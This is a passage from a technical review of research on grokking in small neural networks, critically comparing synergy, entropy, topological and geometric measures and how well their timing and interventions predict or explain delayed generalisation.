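The lowest and highest O-information values, which are all that Clauw and colleagues plotted, can't show a switch from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic information. The search includes pairs of clusters, whose O-information is always zero, so the lowest value is never positive and the highest is never negative. The O-information of all ten clusters together could change sign, but it wasn't plotted.

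### Clusters and the Gaussian estimate

Clustering groups neurons with similar outputs, so the calculation leaves out the redundancy between them. Clauw and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may not fully capture how the neurons relate to each other. They don't specify whether they formed new clusters at each checkpoint. If they did, some of the changes in synergy could come from regrouping the neurons.

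They estimated the entropies with a Gaussian copula method, which replaces each variable's values with their ranks, maps the ranks onto a bell curve, and calculates entropies from the correlations between the resulting variables. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* (Ince, Giordano and colleagues, 2016) explains that the method makes no assumption about each variable's distribution but does assume a particular form for the relationships between variables. Its estimate of the information shared by two variables is therefore a lower bound. O-information adds and subtracts such quantities, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

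Because the method uses only correlations between pairs, it can't detect the kind of synergy in modular addition. Any two of the numbers $a$, $b$ and $a+b \bmod 97$ are uncorrelated, so the estimate would be about zero instead of the correct −6.6 bits.

The O-information can detect synergy in ordinary sums. *Localizing synergies of hidden factors across complex systems* (2025) shows that a set of independent Gaussian variables and their noisy sum never has a positive O-information. For example, if two independent Gaussian variables each have a correlation of 0.6 with their noisy sum, the O-information of the three is −0.27 bits. The synergy that Clauw and colleagues measured must be of this simpler kind, which doesn't require the network to have learned anything about remainders.

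Liardi and colleagues tested how much synergy such pairwise models miss. They generated data with higher-order structure and fitted models that reproduced the means and covariances to within about 1%. These models still underestimated synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables. Researchers could check whether the five phases depend on the estimator by using one without the Gaussian assumption, such as *SΩI* (2024), which trains a neural network to make the estimate.

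Finding a synergistic group also means little without a baseline. Liardi and colleagues found that synergy outweighs redundancy in about 63% of all possible correlation matrices for three Gaussian variables. With eight variables, they needed more than 1,000 random draws to find one system where redundancy dominated. Trained neurons aren't random draws, but the best of 1,013 groups will often look synergistic whatever the network has learned. A rise in synergy is more informative than its presence, provided the rise exceeds what the same search finds in shuffled or untrained networks.

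Small samples can also create false synergy. Gehlen and colleagues simulated three independent variables, each sorted into 50 bins, and with 10,000 samples they got an average O-information of −3.1 bits instead of the true value of zero. This is probably a minor problem for Clauw and colleagues, who didn't use bins. They used only the 45 correlations between ten clusters, and the training set alone has about 3,760 pairs.

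### The early peak and the synergistic subnetwork

Clauw and colleagues suggest that a small synergy peak early in training predicts whether a network will grok. The peak appeared in networks with weight decays of 0.1 and 2 and in networks with initial weights multiplied by 8, all of which grokked. With weight decays of 10 and 50, synergy was lower and the networks never grokked. When they multiplied the initial weights by 1 or 50, synergy dropped quickly and didn't recover. They say they would need more models and statistical tests to confirm the pattern.

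The failed runs are a weak comparison because their weight decay may be too strong for the networks to learn even their training pairs. In AdamW's usual form, each step removes a share of every weight equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the runs' learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of each weight per step, and a weight decay of 50 removes 150%, which flips the weight's sign. A better test would check whether the early peak also appears in networks that memorise but have too little data to learn the rule. If it did, the peak would not predict grokking.

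Their other test was meant to show that synergistic neurons cause generalisation. They took the most synergistic group of clusters from the emergence phase, set all other neurons to zero, and trained that group alone. For the network with low weight decay, they used a group from delayed emergence.

- With a weight decay of 0.1, the group reached about the same test accuracy as the full network, but less suddenly.
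- With a weight decay of 2.0, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network.
- With the enlarged initial weights, it took about as long as the full network.

They also trained the remaining neurons without the synergistic group, but concede that the contrast between the two groups was "not that large" in the networks that had gone straight to emergence. If both groups can learn the rule, synergy hasn't identified the neurons that matter. The synergistic group's success may only show that a smaller network can also grok, and the experiment would need randomly chosen groups of the same size to rule this out. Doshi and colleagues, by comparison, found a clear contrast when they removed neurons by inverse participation ratio.

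### Emergence and information decomposition

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Their framework, partial information decomposition, divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

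$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique to } X_1 + \text{unique to } X_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

The data supply only three equations for these four unknowns, so one has to choose a definition of redundancy or synergy, and researchers disagree about which is best. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose $Y$ is 1 when two random bits are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Together, the two carry 0.81 bits of information about $Y$. Under one definition that Riedl and Rosas use, 0.31 bits of this information are synergistic, while under another, 0.5 bits are.

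O-information is calculated without a target variable, so Clauw and colleagues' clusters could be synergistic in ways unrelated to the right answer, and their results don't meet this criterion for emergence. Riedl and Rosas accept O-information as a practical summary for large systems, where a full decomposition is impossible, but warn that it mixes redundancy and synergy. They recommend reporting O-information alongside the total strength of the dependence, comparing it with a random baseline of the same size, and trying more than one way of dividing the system into parts. They also advise removing parts of the system before making claims about its mechanism.

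Riedl and Rosas cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support for a conjecture about grokking. According to the conjecture, synergistic solutions are hard to find because changing one weight at a time barely improves the loss. Redundancy should therefore dominate during memorisation, and synergy should abruptly replace it when the network generalises. Riedl and Rosas would count the conjecture as confirmed if the O-information of the hidden layer turned from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy and penalising this change delayed the jump. They would count it as false if O-information changed smoothly along with training accuracy.

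The existing results fit this prediction poorly. Clauw and colleagues found that synergy rises before generalisation, then falls while redundancy rises and test accuracy improves. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) also found a change opposite to the predicted one. They trained a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to classify small images of dresses, sneakers and bags. The O-information of its three output scores jumped from negative to positive at the transition they call grokking.

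This is only indirect evidence against the conjecture, which concerns hidden neurons. The model's training accuracy levelled off near 70%, so it never fitted its training data as a grokking network does. Positive O-information isn't a general sign of success. A perfect classifier that outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for the other two would have an O-information of −0.42 bits if the classes were equally common.

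Pomarico and colleagues also trained a model on satellite images of farmland, and it overfitted. Its O-information rose more gradually and stayed negative. In both tasks, a moderate peak came one training sweep before the main change, so the peak did not distinguish the model that generalised better from the one that overfitted.

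## Timing studies: which measures move before or after test accuracy

Synergy and the excluded loss change before test accuracy does, and in some runs the weight norm does too. The length of this lead depends on two thresholds that researchers choose. Even a long and reliable lead doesn't show that the change is a sign of coming generalisation, because any change early in training comes before grokking.

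### How researchers compute a lead

Researchers usually pick a threshold for the measure and record the first step at which the measure passes it. They do the same for test accuracy, which gives the grokking step, and subtract:

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{grok}} - t_{\text{measure}}.$$

In one of Golwala's runs on multiplication modulo 97, the measure passed its threshold at step 3,500 and test accuracy passed 95% at step 4,200, so the lead was 700 steps. A negative lead means accuracy passed its threshold first.

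Most accuracy thresholds range from 90% (Truong) to 99% (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026, *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from 99% training accuracy to 98% validation accuracy. A few papers go lower, such as *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which uses 70% and calls the choice a convention. At one weight decay, raising the threshold to 80% lowered the share of networks counted as grokking from 90% to 70%.

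A signal's measured lead also depends on whether accuracy has to stay above the threshold. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires 98% at three evaluations in a row. In one of its runs on nested brackets, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but then fluctuated and didn't meet the requirement until step 11,900. The paper's warning signal also appeared at step 900, so its lead is 11,000 steps under the paper's rule but would be zero if the first crossing counted.

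Researchers have even more freedom in choosing the threshold on the measure, since no one knows in advance what value of a new quantity should count as a change. The threshold in each study below is a score of 0.50, a rise to 2.5 times the value at step 3,000, or a rise to ten times an early baseline.

Even if papers used the same thresholds, their leads in training steps wouldn't be comparable, because how much each step changes the weights depends on the learning rate. When *Early-Warning Signals* lowered the learning rate a hundredfold on one task, the average lead grew from 900 to 112,000 steps.

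### The same activations in three orders

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested how much a measure's timing depends on how one reads the network. The test used the relabelling by logarithms that reveals the waves in multiplication.

Sivasankar trained 180 two-layer transformers, 20 on each of nine tasks, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Three of the tasks were multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 30% of the pairs as training data. The measure describes how far the 512 neurons in the first block agree on a frequency:

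1. Average each neuron's output over all pairs that have the same answer. This gives the neuron a profile, with one number per answer.
2. List the answers in some order and find the strongest Fourier frequency in each profile.
3. Find the most popular frequency and the share $s$ of neurons that have it.
4. Rescale this share to $(s - 1/R)/(1 - 1/R)$, where $R$ is the number of possible frequencies, so that unanimous neurons score 1 and evenly divided neurons score 0.

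A network "synchronises" when this score reaches 0.50. For $p = 97$ there are 48 possible frequencies, so about 51% of the neurons have to share a frequency.

The readings differ only in the order used in the second step. In discrete-log order, each answer is a fixed multiple of the one before it, modulo $p$. For $p = 7$, repeated tripling gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If a neuron's profile alternates between 1 and −1 along this list, it is a wave of a single frequency. In natural order, from 1 to 6, the same profile is 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and its power is split across all three frequencies (22%, 67% and 11%). For a third reading, Sivasankar averaged the scores from 20 random orders.

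The table shows when, on average, each reading synchronised relative to grokking, which Sivasankar defined as 95% test accuracy. The score had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps, and the brackets show how many of the 20 networks met this condition.

| Prime | Discrete-log order | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before (20) | 2,311 after (18) | 2,929 after (17) |
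| 97 | 1,237 before (19) | 1,327 after (11) | 1,143 after (7) |
| 113 | 405 before (20) | 2,306 after (18) | 2,300 after (17) |

The discrete-log reading moved first in 59 of the 60 networks. All three readings used the same activations, but a researcher using the discrete-log reading would conclude that the neurons organise before the network generalises, while one using either of the others would conclude that they organise afterwards. A measure that stays flat until accuracy jumps is therefore weak evidence of a sudden internal change, unless there is reason to think its coordinates suit the network.

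The fixed threshold makes it easier for the discrete-log reading to cross first. For $p = 97$, the 95th percentile of scores in untrained networks was 0.24 in discrete-log order and 0.05 in natural order, so the discrete-log reading had to rise by only 0.26 and the natural-order reading by 0.45. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison with thresholds that required every reading to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level. The discrete-log reading still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime. The order of the readings is therefore well supported, but the size of the leads is less certain. Dropping the 500-step requirement would increase the three leads to 2,850, 1,745 and 890 steps.

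The result for $p = 113$ is also weaker. Those networks grokked early, between steps 2,500 and 3,300, and in 7 of the 20 the neurons synchronised only at or after grokking. Sivasankar has no explanation for this.

The other six tasks used the composition tables of finite groups, such as the permutations of five objects. For these, the measure used irreducible representations, which generalise Fourier waves to any finite group, instead of frequencies. It reached the fixed threshold before random orders did on all six groups. When the comparison used equal rises instead, the measure came first in every comparison on four groups and in 7 of 10 on a fifth. It never came first on the sixth group, the symmetries of a 16-sided polygon, where about half of the networks' structure was in representations that the measure leaves out.

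The number of networks that synchronised before grokking also depended on small details of the calculation. On two of the groups, the code treated a wave and its mirror image as different frequencies, and rounding errors determined which one each neuron counted towards. Correcting this raised the number from 6 to 17 of 20 on one group and from 9 to 18 on the other. When Sivasankar also required the score to hold for 500 steps, the counts fell to 10 and 16.

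### Memorisation leads too

Of the 180 networks, 179 grokked, and all of those memorised their training sets first. On every task, memorisation led grokking by more on average than synchronisation did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore have a positive lead, even if it has nothing to do with the rule. On permutations, half of the networks synchronised before they finished memorising. The comparison between orders avoids this problem because memorisation happens at the same step for every order.

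Synchronisation also says little about when a particular network will grok. Sivasankar ranked the networks within each task by both steps and found a pooled correlation of 0.18. For multiplication modulo 97 it was −0.08. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronisation and grokking varied more than the grokking step itself. Someone who always predicted the task's average grokking step would therefore have done better than someone who waited for synchronisation and added the average gap. (For comparison, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts how close a network is to grokking from the distance between its spectral entropy and a threshold, and finds this more accurate than using the norm or the loss.)

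The first version of Sivasankar's paper called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit. The revised version withdraws both claims. The causal evidence came from changing weight decay after synchronisation, which never altered synchronisation itself. The significance test compared the measure with values from shuffled labels, but every shuffle gave the same value up to rounding error, so the test had no meaningful baseline.

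How much the measured layer matters is also uncertain. In one earlier network trained on addition, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. Sivasankar didn't repeat this test on multiplication.

### Distances between classes

Golwala's measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), needs no knowledge of waves. It takes the network's last hidden representation of up to 1,500 test examples and groups them by their right answer:

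$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{average squared distance between the centres of two groups}}{\text{average squared distance of an example from its group's centre}}.$$

The ratio is high when examples with the same answer lie close together and far from the rest. Golwala flagged a run when the ratio exceeded 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, this happened 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, or 950 on average. A signal based on a moving average of the gradient came about 2,000 steps before that point in three of these runs and 300 to 6,500 steps after it in the other five.

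ILDR's lead is consistent, but part of it is the time accuracy takes to climb to 95%. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the flag. It was 7% in one run, between 32% and 37% in three, and 99% in the last. In most of these runs, accuracy was already rising around the time of the flag, so a lower accuracy threshold would have shortened the lead. ILDR also uses the test examples and their correct answers, so it isn't independent of the test set.

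Golwala found longer leads on harder tasks, with 2,900 steps for division and 14,800 for composing permutations, each in a single run. The suggested explanation is that the network organises its representation before its output layer can use it. Researchers can check this by refitting the output layer.

The lead disappeared with more training data. It was 3,400 steps with 20% of the pairs, 500 with 30%, −500 with 40% and 0 with 50%. Golwala attributes this to the representation and accuracy changing together when data is plentiful. But the 40% and 50% networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and no flag could come before the baseline at step 3,000, so the method couldn't have found a substantial lead in those runs even if there was one.

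Golwala also treats ILDR as evidence of a phase transition, because its variance in one run reportedly fell 1,696-fold after grokking. The standard deviation was 122% of the mean before grokking and 62% after it, so a fall that large would mean that the average ILDR had dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier value, yet ILDR is supposed to rise when a network generalises. A 1,696-fold increase in variance would fit the other numbers better, but it would not show that the representation had stabilised.

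All of Golwala's unmodified runs grokked, so they can't show how often the flag would go up in a network that never generalises.

### The order of two training steps

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured the commutator defect, which compares two ways of taking the same pair of training steps. Take two random batches of training data, $A$ and $B$. Update the weights on $A$ and then on $B$, go back, and update them on $B$ and then on $A$. If the two end points are $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$, the defect is

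$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients at the starting point. The order makes no difference if the gradients don't change as the weights move, so the defect depends on the curvature of the loss.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0.5. Batch $A$ pulls it towards 0 and batch $B$ towards 1, and each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The weight ends at 0.505 if $A$ comes first and at 0.495 if $B$ does. The difference is 0.01 and each first step has length 0.05, so the defect is $0.01/0.05^2 = 4$.

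If the batches instead pull towards 0.49 and 0.51 with the same curvature, the defect is 200. It is 50 times as large only because the gradients are smaller. Gradients also shrink when a network fits its training data, so a rising defect could partly reflect memorisation, unless the curvature shrinks too.

On arithmetic modulo 97, Xu found that the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised. *Early-Warning Signals*, also by Xu, extends this finding to tasks with commands and nested brackets. It counts a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early baseline. On commands, 12 of 13 networks grokked, 11 after a warning and one without any. On brackets, 15 of 16 grokked, and the per-run results show that the warning came first in all 15.

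The paper highlights a close relationship between the lead and the grokking step. On commands, it fits

$$\text{lead} = 0.149\, t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18},$$

which explains 99% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. This sounds like a forecasting rule, but one has to know the grokking step to use it. The close fit is also partly automatic. Warnings on this task came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000, so in the slower runs the lead was nearly the same number as the grokking step. The warning itself was much less informative. In two runs with the same learning rate, it came at step 1,500, and one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

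The paper gives no false-alarm rate. The defect also grew 30- to 50-fold in arithmetic networks that didn't grok, so a tenfold rise isn't specific to grokking. Grokking and non-grokking networks differ in how far the defect eventually rises, which one can't know when the warning comes.

### Testing detectors on runs that never grok

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict whether a network would grok, at a time when other researchers had not yet looked closely at false alarms. They trained transformers on addition modulo 97 and on permutations, and saw that the training loss oscillated early in runs that later generalised. They measured how strong these oscillations were over the first 400 steps. In an example run on addition, the network had memorised its training set by step 300 and generalised near step 7,000.

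Notsawo and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of maps with learning rate on one axis and weight decay on the other. One shows the strength of the early oscillations and the other shows validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The maps look similar, but they don't derive a prediction rule from the similarity and report its error rate. They also count every network that generalises as grokking, with or without a delay, so the oscillations may indicate which settings generalise rather than which ones generalise after a delay. The method doesn't predict when validation accuracy will rise.

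Wang, Ying and Kanamori reported false alarms. At each step, they recorded the log-probability that a transformer gave to the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples, and summarised these values with 19 quantiles. They fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles change over each short window of training. The residual, which is the relative error of this rule, rises when the network's outputs stop changing in a simple way. They raised an alarm when the residual exceeded ten times the run's baseline for two windows in a row.

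Their test set had 5 networks that grokked addition and 12 that didn't:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Under the middle rule, only 4 of the 10 alarms were correct, though training stopped after 6,000 steps, so some of the false alarms could have come from networks that would have grokked later. The lead is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On a second set of 16 runs, 5 of which grokked, the same rule raised no alarms. Wang and colleagues conclude only that the residual can help identify parts of training worth inspecting, not that it predicts grokking in general.

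They also compared the residual with the weight norm. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random grokking run above a random non-grokking run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they scored each of 22 runs by its highest value, the norm had an AUROC of 0.98 and the residual 0.41. But when they chose thresholds that gave both measures the same false-alarm rate on another set of runs, the residual detected 75% of the grokking runs, a median of 274 steps early, and the norm detected none. A measure can therefore separate the two kinds of run well and still be useless as a warning. The runs were easy to separate by norm because they differed in weight decay, which directly affects the norm.

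### Forecasts with a limit on false alarms

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that researchers should report a lead only with a limit on false alarms. Howe's limit was 5%, and the training and test data each included at least five runs that never reached the target. Some of these runs should contain an obstacle that makes success impossible, since an alarm on a run that stopped too early might have been correct.

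Howe first applied this standard to 466 existing grokking runs. On handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms among the runs that had learned the wrong structure. The weight norm also worked on ordinary runs. But on runs whose norm had been held at unusual values, the median warning from both the norm and the combined forecaster fell to zero.

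On arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some networks had formed the right internal structure but could not generalise for another reason, and they showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to grok. Neurons' phases can likewise be in place in networks that never generalise. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure, and it raised false alarms in a planned follow-up test.

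Howe had more success with small language models. The target was the induction head, a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. This head depends on the previous-token head, which attends to the word just before the current one. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starts. They acquired the copying ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

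The alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10, a median of 975 steps before the networks acquired the copying ability. Networks with earlier alarms also acquired the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.98. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. A high rank correlation is therefore not enough to show that a signal can forecast the change, because a signal that detects the change as it happens will also have one.

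Howe then tested the rule in new settings without changing it. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This prediction was right for all 10 wider models and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different language. There were no false alarms in six models that couldn't learn to copy.

The rule failed in two further tests. In a language where the previous word was useful for reasons other than copying, the alarm went off in all 10 models that couldn't learn to copy. Requiring an early sign of copying at the same time removed these false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. In the other test, halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the ability, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps couldn't work in general. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the number of steps the ability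 took to appear. Howe based a new rule on this ratio, under which an alarm at step 5,000 predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule was correct in all five runs of a final test.

These are the best-tested forecasts of an abrupt change in this literature, and the corrected rule gave no false alarms in 33 models built to fail. But they don't forecast grokking, because an induction head gives a network a new skill, whereas grokking is generalisation that arrives after a network has memorised its data. They also depend on knowing which component must form first. Researchers know a lot about the final circuit for modular addition, but Howe's arithmetic runs show that finding its structure isn't enough to tell whether a network will generalise.

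### Loops that form when accuracy rises, or later

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the circle on which a network places its numbers. It treated the embedding as a cloud of $p$ points and joined any two points closer than a distance $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, loops appear and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the range of $\varepsilon$ over which it exists.

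With 197 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.03 apart, so a loop appears at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. It lasts until $\varepsilon$ is about 1.73, when triangles of joined points span the circle. Random points produce only short-lived loops. A trained embedding combines several frequencies and some noise, so its loops are less clean than the ideal circle's.

Tang and colleagues trained transformers and MLPs on addition with three primes, three training fractions and five random starts for each combination. In the transformers with $p = 197$, the longest persistence stayed near 0.08 throughout the plateau and then rose sharply to between 0.20 and 0.25. To avoid choosing thresholds, they compared the changes in accuracy and in the topological measures between checkpoints and looked for the time shift at which these matched best. Accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before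 the topological measures in transformers, and at about the same time in MLPs. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the lag in the transformers is only two checkpoints.

They interpret the lag as a sign that the network learns the right answers first and simplifies its geometry afterwards, which would fit the continued fall in embedding rank after grokking. Because of the lag, loops can't be used to predict grokking in these transformers. They are more promising as an order parameter, because the loop measure stays at one level before grokking and moves to another around the time it happens. When at least 20% of the training labels were shuffled, the transformers didn't generalise within 60,000 steps and the link between accuracy and topology largely disappeared.

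How the persistence of loops changes during grokking depends on the task and on where in the network the loops are measured. On handwritten digits, where the answers don't form a circle, the longest persistence grew slowly and no dominant loop appeared. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) adds up the persistence of all loops among the network's representations of 300 test examples, without first putting them on a common scale. This total fell across grokking in 10 of 12 arithmetic runs, whereas Tang and colleagues saw the total in the embedding rise. They also found that the longest persistence rose while the total fell in the deepest hidden layer of some MLPs.

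### Timing of the measures compared

The leads below were measured with different thresholds and learning rates, so their sizes can't be used to rank the measures. "Unclear" means that the published results don't establish whether the change is gradual or abrupt.

| Measure and source | Timing relative to test accuracy | Shape of the change | Setup | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss (Mehendale and Chopra) | Before: halfway 1,026 steps earlier | Gradual | Transformers, addition | 29 |
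| Restricted loss (Mehendale and Chopra) | Before: halfway 1,966 steps earlier | Gradual, then faster | Transformers, addition | 29 |
| Weight norm (*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*) | Before | Gradual | Several configurations | 14 with a delay |
| Weight norm, 25% fall (Golwala) | After: 450 steps | Gradual | Transformers, multiplication | 8 |
| Embedding rank (Truong) | Begins before, 90% complete about 18,000 steps after | Gradual | MLPs, addition | 6 per setting |
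| Synergy (Clauw and colleagues) | Rises before, falls as accuracy rises | Up and down | Two-layer network, addition | 5 per setting |
| Spectral entropy (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*) | Before | Unclear | Hidden representations | 10 per condition |
| Neuron agreement, discrete-log order (Sivasankar) | Before: 405 to 1,960 steps | Unclear | Transformers, multiplication | 60 |
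| Neuron agreement, natural order (Sivasankar) | After: 1,327 to 2,311 steps | Unclear | Same networks | 60, of which 47 synchronised |
| Class-distance ratio (Golwala) | Before: 950 steps | Unclear | Transformers, multiplication | 8 |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Before: 600 to 1,600 steps | Abrupt | Transformers, arithmetic | Several, over six operations |
| Commutator defect (*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*) | Before: 200 to 112,000 steps | Abrupt | Transformers, commands and brackets | 27 that grokked |
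| Spectral residual (Wang and colleagues) | Before in 4 of 5: 1,068 steps | Abrupt | Transformers, addition | 5 grokking, 12 others |
| Early loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | First 400 steps | Not applicable | Transformers, addition and permutations | Sweep of settings |
| Previous-token score (Howe) | Before the copying ability: 975 steps | Unclear | Small language models, not grokking | 30 |
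| Longest-lived loop (Tang and colleagues) | About 1,000 steps after in transformers, together in MLPs | Abrupt | Addition | 5 per setting |

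## Experiments that change a measure and watch the delay

A measure that moves before test accuracy in every run could be helping to cause grokking, or be a by-product of whatever causes it. Weight decay, for example, might shrink the weights and separately help the Fourier circuit form. The weight norm would then fall before test accuracy rose, even if the fall contributed nothing. More timing data can't distinguish these possibilities, so some researchers change the measure directly and check whether the delay before grokking changes.

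### What an intervention has to hold fixed

Such an experiment is informative only if it changes the measure and little else. The weight-decay test behind Sivasankar's withdrawn causal claim did not change the measure. The runs should also start from the same weights and training pairs, because the step at which grokking occurs can vary threefold between random starts.

It is hard to change one measure without side effects. To test whether low rank speeds up grokking, Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of a weight matrix throughout training. One can cap the rank at 16, for example, by writing the matrix as the product of a matrix with 16 columns and a matrix with 16 rows. But training two factors differs from training one matrix, even without a cap, so they compared each capped network with one that used the same kind of product at full rank.

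Compared with this control, capping the rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's neurons at 32, 24 or 16 never made the networks grok earlier on average, although the finished solution needs only 13 directions there. Capping the embedding's rank stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Low rank would have seemed to help if the capped networks had been compared with ordinary ones. The paper concludes that a fall in rank is a signature of grokking, not its cause. The timing supports this, since the neurons' input matrix lost rank fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy had reached 95%.

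An intervention can also be too blunt to test a specific cause. Xu confined training to the 16 directions in which the weights had moved most, and none of 12 networks grokked, but confining a network with 290,000 weights to any 16 directions would have prevented grokking. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, suppressing the geometry behind the commutator defect delayed or prevented grokking in all three families of tasks, while mildly boosting it helped on commands and brackets but had no effect on arithmetic. Many kinds of interference can slow training, so a delay is weaker evidence for a specific cause than a speed-up is.

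A redesigned network often differs from the baseline in several properties at once, so *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) tests all 16 combinations of four components in a 960-run experiment.

### Does grokking have an entropy threshold?

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* proposes that the spectral entropy of a model's last hidden representation both predicts grokking and is its main driver. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97 and measured this entropy on 512 training examples every 200 steps. It fell gradually from about 0.78 and averaged 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, at step 14,360 on average. They report that entropy fell below 0.609 in all 10 runs, on average 1,020 steps before grokking.

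However, the threshold is the average entropy at the grokking step in the same runs used to test it, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy was falling steadily, the run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed the threshold. Three of five replication runs also grokked while their entropy was above it.

The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which dates the collapse to the first time entropy falls by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, about four times the average rate before grokking. The results therefore suggest that entropy falls faster shortly before grokking, but not that every run has to cross a particular threshold. When the task was composing permutations, this rule detected a collapse before grokking in only 5 of 10 runs.

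The paper also gives a forecast of the number of training steps left at entropy $\tilde H$:

$$\text{steps left} \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps. It explains 54% of the variance in the remaining time, and a forecast for a single run has a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps, which is wide when the average run groks at step 14,360. For the run that grokked at an entropy of 0.654, the formula would have predicted another 1,500 steps at the moment of grokking. The paper also reports an average error of 4.1%, measured just before grokking as a share of the whole run. At that point, predicting that grokking is about to happen would have almost no error.

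### Mixing representations

To test whether entropy matters causally, the researchers tried to keep it high. At every training step, they mixed 90% of each example's representation with 10% of another's from the same batch. The network had to give the right answer from both the original and the mixed version.

| Condition | Networks that grokked | Average grokking step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
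| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 5,020 |
| Mixing, with the weight norm matched to ordinary training | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 8,304 |

The evidence that mixing alone delays grokking is weak ($p = 0.044$). The evidence for a delay with matched norms is much stronger ($p = 0.00005$), and the paper concludes that entropy collapse drives grokking more directly than the norm does.

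This conclusion holds only if mixing affects little besides entropy, which is doubtful. Mixing adds noise to the representation and changes the training loss, and either could slow learning regardless of entropy. Mixing also doesn't raise entropy directly. If the two examples are unrelated, it multiplies the variance in every direction by $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so each direction keeps its share of the total and the entropy stays the same. Any rise in entropy must come from how the network adapts to the mixing, and that adaptation could delay grokking in other ways. The researchers list altered gradients and changes inside the optimiser as side effects they didn't rule out, and they call their evidence "interventional" rather than causal.

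The experiment also lacks a condition that rescales the weights without mixing, so it can't separate the effects of rescaling and mixing. According to the paper, mixing kept entropy from falling below 0.609, yet all 10 networks grokked. If that is right, crossing the threshold isn't necessary for grokking.

### Entropy also collapses in a network that never groks

The paper's own counterexample is an MLP trained on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task grokked at step 1,600.

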